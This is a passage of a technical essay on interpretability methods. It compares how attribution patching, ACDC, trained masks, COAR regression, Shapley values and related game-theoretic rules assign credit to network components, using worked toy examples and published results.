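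Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped, comparing the estimates with measured patching effects in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was also large for the residual stream. A high correlation shows that the estimates vary across the model in nearly the same way as the measured effects, but not that they have the right size.

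Gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly in part because the rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants. No credit passes back through queries and keys, so a component would get no credit for changing where later heads attend, which is mainly how the S-Inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that a closer analysis of self-attention and a more careful choice of rules could help.

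### What a perfect approximation would still miss

All of these corrections aim to match activation patching more closely, but a perfect match would return leave-one-out values, including zeros for components with duplicates. Chen and colleagues' OR gate is an example. Its output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the number of active heads out of two. When both heads are active, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a leave-one-out value of zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0.

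| Method | Each head's score |
|---|---|
| Exact patching from the clean run | 0 |
| Slope at the clean run | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both heads together | ½ |
| Shapley | ½ |

Moving both heads together reveals their contribution because the path passes through states where neither head is fully active. Zhang and Wang object that EAP-IG mixes a component's own effect with its interactions. This criticism is fair if EAP-IG is meant to estimate leave-one-out values, but the same mixing gives duplicates a nonzero score.

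More accurate estimates of single removals don't always lead to better circuits either. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the five-step correction beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG in five of six settings, on two measures of faithfulness. In the sixth, IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the distance from perfect faithfulness grew from 0.0445 for uncorrected attribution patching to 0.0509 with the one-step correction and 0.0544 with five steps. The correction is meant to improve the estimate of each edge's effect in an otherwise clean model, whereas the benchmark tests edges with most of the model corrupted.

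Even integrating over blended inputs doesn't detect dormant backups. In the backup model from the discussion of noising, the backup head outputs nothing on either prompt, so its a − a′ is 0. Attribution patching, relevance patching and EAP-IG therefore all give its outgoing edge a score of 0, however accurate their gradients are.

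## Methods that test many coalitions

A researcher can run the model with many different sets of components removed, instead of removing one component at a time from the intact model. How a method chooses those sets determines which value concept, if any, its scores approximate.

### ACDC as removal in a fixed order

Conmy and colleagues' ACDC keeps a working graph H, which starts as the whole model. It visits components from the output back to the input, and takes three steps for each incoming edge of a component:

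1. Remove the edge from H by giving it its corrupted activation, with all earlier removals still in force.
2. Measure how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

If v is the negative of the divergence, step 2 measures the edge's marginal contribution to the rest of H.

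With an infinite threshold, ACDC would remove every edge, and its measurements would form the marginal vector for a single order, the reverse of the removal order. This vector is efficient but not symmetric. With a finite threshold, the measurements are not efficient either, because after ACDC puts an edge back, the next test starts from the same graph as the previous one and the intermediate values no longer cancel.

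The four-component game shows the difference if we treat its components as edges, test them in the order A, B, C, D and set τ to 0.1.

| Edge | Score if every edge is removed | Score in ACDC | ACDC's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | keep |
| B | 0 | 0 | remove |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | keep |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | keep |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.6 | |

C contributes nothing without A, so full removal gives it a score of 0. ACDC puts A back before testing C, so A and C each score 0.6 for the same 0.6 of the behaviour. ACDC removes B because D is still there, and then has to keep D. If it had tested D first, it would have removed D and kept B.

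Conmy and colleagues observed the same thing with an OR gate in a toy transformer. The order also mattered in a trained two-layer model that continues repeated sequences. ACDC did better there when it went through each layer's heads in increasing order of index instead of the default decreasing order. A head's index is only a label, so the symmetry axiom fails here in practice.

Running ACDC in many random orders and averaging the scores would restore symmetry but not efficiency. Each edge of an OR pair would score 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, averaging ½. Each edge of an AND pair would score 1 every time, because ACDC always puts the first edge back before testing the second, so the pair's scores would total 2.

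ACDC also violates linearity, because the coalitions it tests depend on the values it has already measured. For example, with an AND pair worth 1 and the same threshold of 0.1, both edges score 1 and stay. If we divide the metric by 20, a linear rule would give each edge 0.05. But ACDC removes the first edge because its score of 0.05 is below the threshold, and the second edge then scores 0.

Scores within a single run aren't strictly comparable either, because the graph shrinks as ACDC works backwards from the output, yet ACDC applies the same threshold throughout. For the Greater-Than task, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. It tested the edges into the output with almost the whole model intact, but the last edges near the input with fewer than 70 others left. By then few edges with duplicate functions remain, so an edge that would have scored zero in the intact model may have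 become indispensable.

The threshold only loosely bounds the final circuit's divergence. The scores of the removed edges sum to v(N) minus the value of the circuit, and each is below τ, so the divergence is less than τ times the number of edges removed. On a task of completing Python documentation, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 of 1,377 edges, which gives a bound of about 128. The measured divergence was 1.2.

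ACDC can easily discard components that work against the behaviour. Removing an edge from the intact model can't lower the divergence, but removing one after other edges are gone can, and ACDC always discards an edge when this happens. Conmy and colleagues needed very small thresholds to recover the IOI heads that push against the right name. The logit difference caused another problem. When an early version of ACDC maximised it, the value moved between 1.5 and 5.0 during one run, compared with 3.55 for the intact model. A rule based on matching the intact model's value would keep a helpful head when the current value is too low and discard the same head when it is too high.

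### Masks trained by gradient descent

A researcher can train a mask over all edges together instead of deciding about them one at a time. Each edge k has a probability θ_k of being intact. Training adjusts these probabilities to keep the predictions close to the intact model's, with a penalty λ per edge to favor smaller circuits.

If each edge is simply on or off, independently of the others, the expected metric is the multilinear extension f(θ). Training then maximises

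f(θ) − λ · Σ θ_k.

The slope of f with respect to θ_k is edge k's average marginal contribution when every other edge j is intact with probability θ_j. Raising θ_k therefore helps exactly when this average exceeds λ. The average is a multinomial value in Carreras and Puente's sense, but its coalition distribution changes after every update. If all probabilities start at ½, the first update uses Banzhaf values. By the end of training, nearly all the probability is on one coalition, so each update compares λ with what each edge adds to the finished circuit.

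A mask tends to keep only one of two duplicate edges. Suppose the edges are intact with probabilities x and y, and either one is enough for a value of 1. Their average contributions are then 1 − y and 1 − x. If x is slightly larger than y, the first edge contributes more, so the gap grows until x = 1 and y = 0. Random noise in training can determine which edge is kept. For an AND pair, which needs both edges for a value of 1, the average contributions are y and x. Both edges survive if their probabilities start above λ, the penalty per edge, but both disappear if they start below it, even when the pair is worth far more than its total penalty of 2λ.

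Li and Janson use a version called uniform gradient sampling. It sets most edges fully on or off in each run, and gives the rest a mixture of the clean activation and its replacement, with a mixing weight α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only the mixed edges supply gradients. A slope at a single point can be badly wrong, as attribution patching shows. But if F(α) is the metric at mixing weight α, the average slope is

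∫ F′(α) dα = F(1) − F(0),

which is the exact effect of removing the edge given the current state of the others. Some of those others are mixed too, so this isn't quite a marginal contribution in the original game. However, an edge is mixed with probability θ(1 − θ), which is at most ¼ and shrinks as training settles.

On the IOI task with counterfactual ablation, this method found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220. The circuit had 52 per cent fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence, and 48 per cent less divergence than the best ACDC circuit of a similar size. But trained masks may be more likely to find circuits that aren't there. Conmy and colleagues scrambled a model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then looked for subnetworks that imitated the original model. Masks over components had some success in finding them, especially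 with zero ablation, and Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that the method can produce structure that the model doesn't have.

### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat attribution as a prediction problem. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), removes a random set containing a fixed share of the components, records the model's output, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits

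v(S) ≈ b + Σ w_i, summed over all i in S,

by linear regression, and the coefficient w_i is component i's score.

To see which value concept this approximates, suppose first that each component is intact independently with probability q. Let X_i be 1 if i is intact and 0 otherwise. These variables are uncorrelated, so with unlimited data the least-squares coefficient is

w_i = Cov(X_i, v) / Var(X_i).

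Let E₁ be the average of v when i is intact and E₀ the average when it is removed. Then Cov(X_i, v) = q(1 − q)(E₁ − E₀) and Var(X_i) = q(1 − q), so w_i = E₁ − E₀. The other components have the same distribution in both cases, so E₁ − E₀ is i's average marginal contribution. Regression on independently sampled coalitions therefore gives the weighted Banzhaf value score_i(q).

COAR instead keeps exactly k components intact in every run, so no pair of runs differs in a single component alone. What the data determine is the effect of swapping one component for another:

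w_i − w_j = average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}),

where T is a random set of k − 1 components other than i and j. The same formula holds for the weighted Banzhaf value, except that the size of T varies. In a model with 22,720 components and q = 0.95, the number intact varies by only about 33 around its mean of 21,584, so the two designs should rank components almost identically.

Fixed-size sampling determines the scores only up to an additive constant. If we add a constant c to every coefficient and subtract kc from b, all the predictions stay the same. In the four-component game with two components intact, scores of 0.3 for A and C and 0.2 for B and D fit exactly as well as 0.1 for A and C and 0 for B and D. The sum of the scores is therefore arbitrary, and the data alone don't guarantee that a null player scores zero. Varying the number of removed components would fix this.

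Shah and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers, measuring the correct class's logit minus the next highest logit. They removed components by setting their weights to zero. To test the scores, they removed new random sets of components of the same size and correlated the predicted outputs with the measured ones.

| Model | Components | Share removed | Random sets for fitting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
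| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |

On the ResNet-50, leave-one-out scores were the best of the alternatives, with a correlation of only 0.34. Two methods based on integrated gradients, one of them neuron conductance, did poorly on all the image classifiers.

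Some of COAR's lead is built into this test, because its additive model is fitted by least squares to the same kind of coalition used for testing. COAR also beat the alternatives when Shah and colleagues removed other shares of the components, which is stronger evidence in its favour. On the ResNet-18, for example, its correlation fell only to 0.68 when they removed 15 per cent instead of 10. Removing 5 per cent of the ResNet-50 takes out 1,136 filters at once, so using leave-one-out scores means predicting the effect of many simultaneous removals from experiments that each remove one filter.

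The correlations also show how much these components interact. In an additive game, 100,000 random sets would be more than enough to recover all 22,720 effects exactly, and the correlation would be 1. For GPT-2, the correlation rose to 0.89 when the tests removed 1 per cent of the components and fell to 0.83 when they removed 5 per cent, as expected if interactions matter more when more components are missing.

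Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose components to remove. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on images with a planted blue square, which made it mistake other images with the square for aeroplanes. Removing 25 filters raised its accuracy on images with the square from 37 to 84 per cent and changed its accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point. This is good evidence that the scores predict joint effects. However, COAR gives each of two duplicate components only 5 per cent of their joint effect when 95 per cent of components are left intact.

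### Shapley values from random orders

To estimate Shapley values, a researcher can remove all the components one at a time in a random order, record how the metric changes at each removal, and average each component's changes over many such orders. The estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of orders, meaning that they sum to the total change in the metric. Symmetry, which requires interchangeable components to receive equal values, is guaranteed only in the limit of many orders.

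One order for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 144 ablated runs per prompt and gives one sample of each head's contribution. In the ten-head game of Aghilar and colleagues, the contributions of head 8.6 covered a range of 1.5. Their standard deviation is therefore at most 0.75, so averaging over 100 orders would give a standard error of at most 0.075. That would take 14,400 runs per prompt for the heads and 3.2 million for the 32,000 edges.

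Testing many coalitions predates circuit discovery. In 2004, Keinan and colleagues proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis for lesion experiments, which damage parts of a brain or an artificial network to find out what those parts do. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) brought Shapley values to deep networks. Li and Janson note that *Neuron Shapley* replaced absent components with their averages over the training data.

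*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* applies the lesion method to networks of several sizes. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, penalizing large weights during training strongly affected how the work was distributed across neurons. Removing the 40 highest-scoring of 200 hidden neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with the penalty, but only to 50 per cent in those trained without it. In networks that had no penalty and only just enough neurons for the task, the size of a neuron's weights was a poor guide to its Shapley value.

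The largest model in the study was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses which ones process each token. The players were the 256 experts, and the tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in an early layer dominated all three. Removing it alone lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent, from 87.8 per cent, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

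The researchers then tested the arithmetic scores on a separate set of school mathematics problems, where the intact model got about 65 per cent right. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking carried over to a related task. Removing experts one at a time would probably have found the dominant expert too, so the extra compute needed to test many coalitions is easier to justify for experts with partial substitutes.

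Some scores called Shapley values don't come from ablation games. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines a coalition's value as the joint entropy of its heads' attention patterns over 500 mathematics problems. Entropy measures how varied the patterns are. Computing it doesn't involve removing any heads, so the score describes how the heads' attention patterns vary together, not how the heads affect the output.

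The calculation also has two problems. It keeps only single heads and pairs, and it reverses the sign of each pair's dividend. It uses H_i + H_j − H_ij, where H is entropy, but the Harsanyi formula gives H_ij − H_i − H_j. A head therefore gains credit for duplicating others when it should lose credit.

In BERT's first layer, almost all the pair terms were 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce. If every head's pattern were different on every example, each head and each pair would have this estimated entropy, and the pair terms would equal it too, whether or not the heads were redundant. The value therefore may not indicate uniform redundancy, as Bouchaffra interprets it.

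Bouchaffra also used the scores to prune GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. Random removal sometimes did better when pruning was limited to about 12 per cent of heads or fewer. The scores therefore contain some information about which heads are dispensable, but random removal is a weak baseline.

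### Measuring non-additivity directly

All value concepts agree on an additive game, so it would help to know how far real games are from additive. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* for features, which are directions in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder finds these features by learning a large dictionary of directions and rewriting each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction has a recognisable meaning.

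For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position as players. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the activation. This left the rest of the activation in place, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the full coalition is the unmodified model. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 coalitions, keeping each feature with probability ½. They fitted an additive model to 256 of these and tested it on the other 128.

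The first-order residual is the share of the variance in v that the best additive model leaves unexplained. For the four-component game with q = ½, we can compute it exactly. The individual scores account for a variance of

¼ · (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.065,

and the two interacting pairs for

1/16 · (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.0325.

The residual is 0.0325/0.0975, or one third. With q = 0.95, the same game has a residual of 3.7 per cent, so a game can look nearly additive just because the experimenter removes very little.

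Ma and colleagues studied six behaviours, including IOI, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The median residuals ranged from 1.5 to 8.2 per cent at one fairly late layer per model and were usually larger at earlier layers.

| Model and task | Residual at an early layer | Residual at a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying a name | 29.8% | 1.3% |
| Mistral-7B, IOI | 12.7% | 1.5% |
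| Gemma-3 4B, IOI | 22.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 21.5% | 17.7% |

Part of the decline probably reflects how little computation remains after a late layer, since the residual usually also fell for arbitrary directions. Ma and colleagues obtained these directions by rotating the 16 feature contributions within the space they span, keeping their sum the same. The original features had a lower residual than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median residual was 2.2 per cent for the original features and 12.0 per cent for the rotated ones. Both games use the same model and activation, so the choice of players alone can make a game several times more additive.

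Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features improved the predictions in all 18 combinations. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured values, which Ma and colleagues call rank fidelity, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Using 120 randomly chosen triples instead of the pairs gave worse predictions, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more coefficients.

Interactions were much stronger in an experiment on steering, where researchers add features to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The players were 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each applied at a different layer, and v was the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Ma and colleagues measured 1,024 combinations and used half for fitting.

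| Model of the combinations | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effects only | 64.2% | 0.5874 |
| Individual effects and pairs | 38.9% | 0.7790 |

Here the individual scores explain little more than a third of the variance. One likely reason is that the directions act at different layers, so earlier ones change the activations that later ones modify, whereas the features in the main experiment are all at one point and can't affect each other. Accuracy also changes in jumps, since each answer is either right or wrong. Some of the unexplained variance must be estimation error, because the pairwise model has 137 coefficients fitted to only 512 combinations.

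In games on attention heads, as in the steering experiment, the players span many layers, so the residuals probably won't be as small as those for features at a single layer. Even a small residual doesn't guarantee accurate leave-one-out values. With 16 players and q = ½, for example, the full coalition has a probability of 1 in 65,536. Raising the value of that coalition alone by 1 in an additive game would raise every leave-one-out value by 1 but hardly change the residual.

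### Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings in teams of agents

Lu and colleagues directly compared leave-one-out and Shapley rankings in teams of four to six language-model agents, which are small enough to run every coalition. The average rank correlation was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on whether they removed agents, swapped their models or rewrote their prompts. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens, and altering the top-ranked agents led to similar results with either ranking. They therefore recommend leave-one-out as a substitute for Shapley values when some agents clearly matter much more than others.

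This result applies only loosely to network components, mainly because the number of players differs. In a team of five, the leave-one-out value has a fifth of the weight in the Shapley average, so the two scores agree to some extent by construction. With 144 heads, it has less than one per cent of the weight. The eight-head game in which the two scores agreed fairly well is also closer in size to the agent teams.

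Agent teams often include an irreplaceable member, such as an orchestrator that assigns the work. Both methods rank such an agent highest, which raises the correlation. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every coalition and ranked only the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past any single head, so fewer components are likely to be indispensable.

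Redundancy lowered the agreement much further. In one set of office tasks, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing to a full team. Leave-one-out gave most agents a score near zero, whereas the Shapley value also counted their contributions to smaller teams. The correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. These correlations are probably the better guide for the IOI circuit, because it has backup heads.

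## Whether the axioms suit the search for circuits

The usual argument for scoring components with Shapley values is that a component's importance is its share of a total, that fair shares satisfy the axioms of linearity, null player, symmetry and efficiency, and that only the Shapley value satisfies all four. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* uses this argument to justify its scores for neural units. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses Shapley values to avoid choosing arbitrary weights for a head's queries, keys and values.

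The uniqueness premise is a theorem. The other two premises come from the problem of dividing a payoff among people with claims on it, so they need a separate defence when the players are attention heads. Most of the criticism concerns explaining predictions by input features, but much of it also applies to circuit discovery. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, conclude that the framework is a poor general solution for measuring importance.

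### Shares of a total

A firm can pay out its profit only once, so its employees' shares have to add up to the profit. Causal effects don't have to add up in this way. If a behaviour needs two heads, removing either one destroys it, so both can have a score of 1 without contradiction. *Feature Importance* (2023) raises the same objection for statistical models, where it isn't clear why the importances of interacting features should be additive.

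Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. They cite Lipton's view that the temperature is the better explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. A network has the same structure if a later head can read its signal from either of two earlier heads. Let v be 1 when the later head and at least one earlier head are intact, and 0 otherwise. The later head's Shapley value is ⅔ and each earlier head's is ⅙. The ranking is sensible, but a reader cannot tell from the ⅔ that the behaviour fails completely without the later head.

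Il Idrissi and colleagues think the other axioms do little to justify an explanation of a model, but they would keep efficiency because it makes the scores add up to a quantity the researcher has chosen to study. That is a good reason to keep it when a method needs shares of that quantity, as *Circuit Fingerprints* does to weight a head's three input channels, but a researcher who only wants to know which heads produce a behaviour does not need shares.

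For linear rules, efficiency can change the ranking as well as set the scale, because it singles out the Shapley weights. But people often regard efficiency as a redundant normalisation when only the ranking matters, as Li and colleagues note.

### Sums of games

Linearity looks out of place for a metric like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not a linear function of the logits. But the axiom is about sums of games, and the divergence is such a sum. Let P be the intact model's distribution over next tokens and P_S the distribution when only S is intact. Then

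−KL(P ‖ P_S) = Σ P(y) log P_S(y) + constant, summed over all tokens y.

Because the weights P(y) are the same for every coalition, a head's score for the divergence under a linear rule is the average of its scores for the log-probabilities of the individual tokens, weighted by P(y). This does not hold for the reversed divergence, KL(P_S ‖ P), because its weights change with S.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the sum of two games means much, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Circuit researchers can answer that they already average over prompts, and each prompt defines a game. But averaging can hide effects that cancel out. A head that adds 1 to every coalition on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest must score 0 under any linear rule.

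Li and colleagues found a worse problem. They judge a ranking by adding players one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and summing the values of the coalitions formed along the way. In one of their examples, the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each of two four-player games but the worst possible for their sum. If the games were two kinds of prompt, the scores would order the components as well as possible for each kind and as badly as possible for the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute this to how many different games share the same scores.

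Dropping linearity isn't safe either. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies the other axioms by giving null players nothing and everyone else an equal share. Under this rule, every active component would be equally important, even in an additive game. They complain that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for a product of independent features that average to zero, because each feature gets an equal share however large it is. This complaint is weaker for circuits, because mean-ablating any one factor makes the product zero, so no mean-ablation experiment could tell the factors apart.

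### Causal order and idle backups

The symmetry axiom gives two interchangeable components equal credit even when one feeds the other. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal to relax this axiom. Asymmetric Shapley values can restrict the average to orders that put causes before their effects. The aim is to give a cause the credit that its effects would otherwise share.

For network components, the result depends on the game. In the serial chain from the discussion of noising, B copies A and the model outputs B's value. The noising game needs both components, so A adds nothing when it arrives first, and B gets all the credit. In the denoising game either component is enough, so A gets all the credit by arriving first. Knowing the causal order therefore doesn't settle which component deserves the credit. The ordinary Shapley value is ½ for each component in both games.

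A defender of symmetry can add that v already reflects the causal structure, because later components recompute when an earlier one is absent. Two components are therefore interchangeable only if no ablation in the game distinguishes them. Asymmetric values depend on what the researcher knows about causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation. This matters less for circuits, because the architecture shows the order of computation.

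Idle backups are a harder case. In the small backup model, the backup outputs nothing on an ordinary run, yet its Shapley value is 0.35. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) treats nonzero scores for irrelevant features as a sign that the Shapley approach is fundamentally flawed, and *Feature Importance* asks why the axioms should refer to every submodel.

The defender replies that the backup matters to anyone who wants to change the model. Deleting the main head removes only 0.3 of the behaviour, so someone trying to eliminate the behaviour has to know about the backup. That seems right, but it supports reporting the backup's two marginal contributions, 0 in normal operation and 0.7 once the main head is gone, rather than their average of 0.35, which describes neither situation.

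### Choosing a set

Circuit researchers usually want a set of components, and a fair way of sharing credit can be a bad way of choosing a set. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy counterexamples to show that the axioms may work against someone selecting features. The same thing happens with three components A, B and D and the game

v(S) = 0.5 if B or D is in S, plus 0.2 if A is in S.

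The Shapley values are 0.25 for B, 0.25 for D and 0.2 for A. A researcher who keeps the two highest-scoring components gets B and D, which are together worth 0.5, but A and B are together worth 0.7, as much as the whole model.

No other symmetric score can solve this for every circuit size. B and D are interchangeable, so they must tie. If A ranks above them, the top single component is A, worth 0.2, although B alone is worth 0.5. If A ranks below them, the top pair is B and D, although A and B are worth more. A rule that breaks symmetry can select the best circuit at every size. For example, switching the components on in the order B, A, D gives them scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which do so. ACDC's dependence on order, which makes it an unfair way to share credit, is therefore useful for finding a small circuit.

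Covert and colleagues looked for counterparts of the axioms for methods that return a set. The counterpart of symmetry is that swapping a member of an optimal set for an interchangeable player outside it gives another optimal set. The counterpart of the null player axiom is that, for any player that contributes nothing, some optimal set excludes it. They found no counterpart of efficiency or linearity, and the remaining properties don't single out one method.

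Faithfulness depends on v at only one coalition, the circuit itself, so it doesn't depend on the components' shares. Circuit completeness requires v at more coalitions. Its simpler version uses both the value of the circuit and the value of the model without it.

| Circuit | Value on its own | Value of the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| B, D | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A, B | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The pair with the highest Shapley values is the less faithful circuit, but removing it does more damage. The circuit {A, B} fails the stricter version, which makes further removals. When B is removed from both, the circuit is worth 0.2, while the full model is worth 0.7 because it still has D. Only the set of all three components passes.

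Shapley values are more useful for this stricter test. If no component ever lowers the metric, a Shapley value of zero means that a component contributes nothing to any coalition, since non-negative numbers with positive weights average to zero only if they are all zero. A circuit that keeps every component with a positive score then leaves out only null players, so it still matches the full model when the same components are removed from both. The Banzhaf value has the same property, but leave-one-out doesn't, because it gives B and D zero. Real models contain heads that lower the metric, so a Shapley value of zero can also result from contributions that cancel.

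### Other ways of sharing credit

Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend choosing from two large families of efficient rules. The Weber set contains every rule that averages players' marginal contributions over orders of the players, with any probabilities for the orders. The Harsanyi set contains every rule that divides each dividend among the players who produce it, in non-negative shares. In the three-component game, every rule in either family gives A 0.2 and splits the other 0.5 between B and D, and the researcher can choose any split. The researcher may therefore favour B over D, although nothing in the game justifies it. Il Idrissi and colleagues also warn that no sharing rule can correct a badly chosen v, and they consider the choice of v more important than the choice of rule.

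The least core starts from the idea that a group shouldn't receive less than it could earn alone. Nagarajan and colleagues define it for games with v(∅) = 0. The scores must sum to v(N), and every coalition S must satisfy

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε,

where x(S) is the total score of the members of S and ε is as small as possible. Heads can't walk out of a model and form their own, so the bargaining story doesn't apply. But the inequality also says that no circuit is worth more than its total score plus ε. A low total therefore rules a circuit out, while a high total guarantees nothing.

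Applying the inequality to component i alone, and then to everything except i, gives

v({i}) − ε ≤ x_i ≤ v(N) − v(N without i) + ε.

A least-core score can't fall more than ε below the add-one-in value or rise more than ε above the leave-one-out value. Nagarajan and colleagues like the least core for this upper limit, which restricts the credit for harmful features like the red marker in their image experiments. They found that Shapley values often gave such features more credit than the least core did.

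Computing the least core exactly requires one constraint per coalition, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite evidence that sampling the coalitions can make harmful features harder to identify. The least core may also contain many solutions, and the egalitarian least core picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues propose further rules that satisfy neither linearity nor efficiency. One fits an additive game to v by minimising the largest error over all coalitions.

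None of this helps with the three-component game. Its least core has ε = 0.25 and a single solution, which gives A a score of 0.2 and B and D 0.25 each. Minimising the largest error gives the same scores. Both rules give B and D equal scores, so they can't select the best circuit at every size either.

### Minimal sets and interaction profiles

Researchers can list minimal sets instead of assigning shares. In the three-component game, the minimal sets that preserve the full value of 0.7 are {A, B} and {A, D}, and those whose removal lowers the value are {A} and {B, D}. These lists show that A is indispensable and that B and D can replace each other, which is hard to guess from scores of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25.

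Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the smallest set sharing a member with every breaking set is a smallest faithful circuit. In the example, {A, B} shares A with {A} and B with {B, D}. Hadad and colleagues use this result to search for small breaking sets first, which gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit.

The proof requires faithfulness to be monotone, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without this condition, "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The model combines the components' outputs by exclusive or (XOR), so two identical signals cancel. The intact model outputs x₂.

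| Components | Output of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | 0 |

The circuit {1, 2, 3} outputs x₂, and removing any single component changes its output. But components 2 and 3 cancel each other, so component 1 alone also outputs x₂. The circuit {2, 4} outputs x₂ too, and no smaller part of it does, but it is twice the size of {1}.

A search that checks only single deletions can stop at a circuit like {1, 2, 3}. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which looks for small sufficient sets of heads and MLPs in two Qwen3 language models, guarantees only that no single component can be deleted while keeping the circuit faithful. Repeating single deletions until none succeeds takes a number of tests quadratic in the number of components. If faithfulness is monotone, one pass is enough, and the result has no faithful proper subset.

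Interaction scores are another option, but one number per pair can mislead. Aghilar and colleagues consider a model that computes the XOR of three random inputs, where knowing any two inputs doesn't help predict the output without the third. Some interaction indices give every pair a score of zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as scores of ±¼.

Aghilar and colleagues instead describe each component by three numbers. Uniqueness is the component's smallest marginal contribution. Redundancy is its add-one-in value minus its uniqueness, and synergy is its largest marginal contribution minus its add-one-in value. In the three-component game, A has a uniqueness of 0.2, B has a redundancy of 0.5, and their other numbers are all 0.

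They applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit. Name Mover 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.24 when it is the only one of the ten intact, but raises it by 0.78 in its best coalition. Pairs of Name Movers showed synergy in some coalitions and redundancy in others, and these effects would partly cancel in a signed average. However, each number depends on one or two extreme coalitions, which a researcher can only be sure of finding by testing every coalition.

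### Coalitions the model never enters

*Explainability is NOT a Game* attributes misleading Shapley values partly to coalitions that shouldn't count. The concern for circuits is that a model never normally runs with half of its heads missing. When the players are the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, half of the Shapley weight for each head falls on coalitions with at most 71 of the other 143. Kumar and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour far from its training data is weak evidence of what it learned. They cite work in which discriminatory models were built to behave fairly on the artificial inputs used by an explanation method, so the explanations hid the discrimination.

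However, circuit researchers can't consistently exclude unnatural coalitions from the Shapley average, because their own tests use them. To test whether 26 heads perform the IOI task, they remove the other 118, which leaves a coalition as unnatural as most of those in the average.

Researchers could still confine themselves to mild removals from the intact model and one test of the finished circuit, but a small circuit can pass that test because errors cancel. Suppose a model's output is the sum of 41 components, where A contributes 1, twenty others contribute 0.05 each, and the last twenty contribute −0.05 each. The intact output is 1. Removing any one of the small components changes the output by only 0.05, and A alone reproduces the intact output exactly. But removing just the twenty positive components reduces the output to 0. Averaging over coalitions doesn't expose the problem either,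 because the game is additive and every value concept gives each small component a score of 0.05 or −0.05. A researcher who discards components with low scores will therefore discard all forty.

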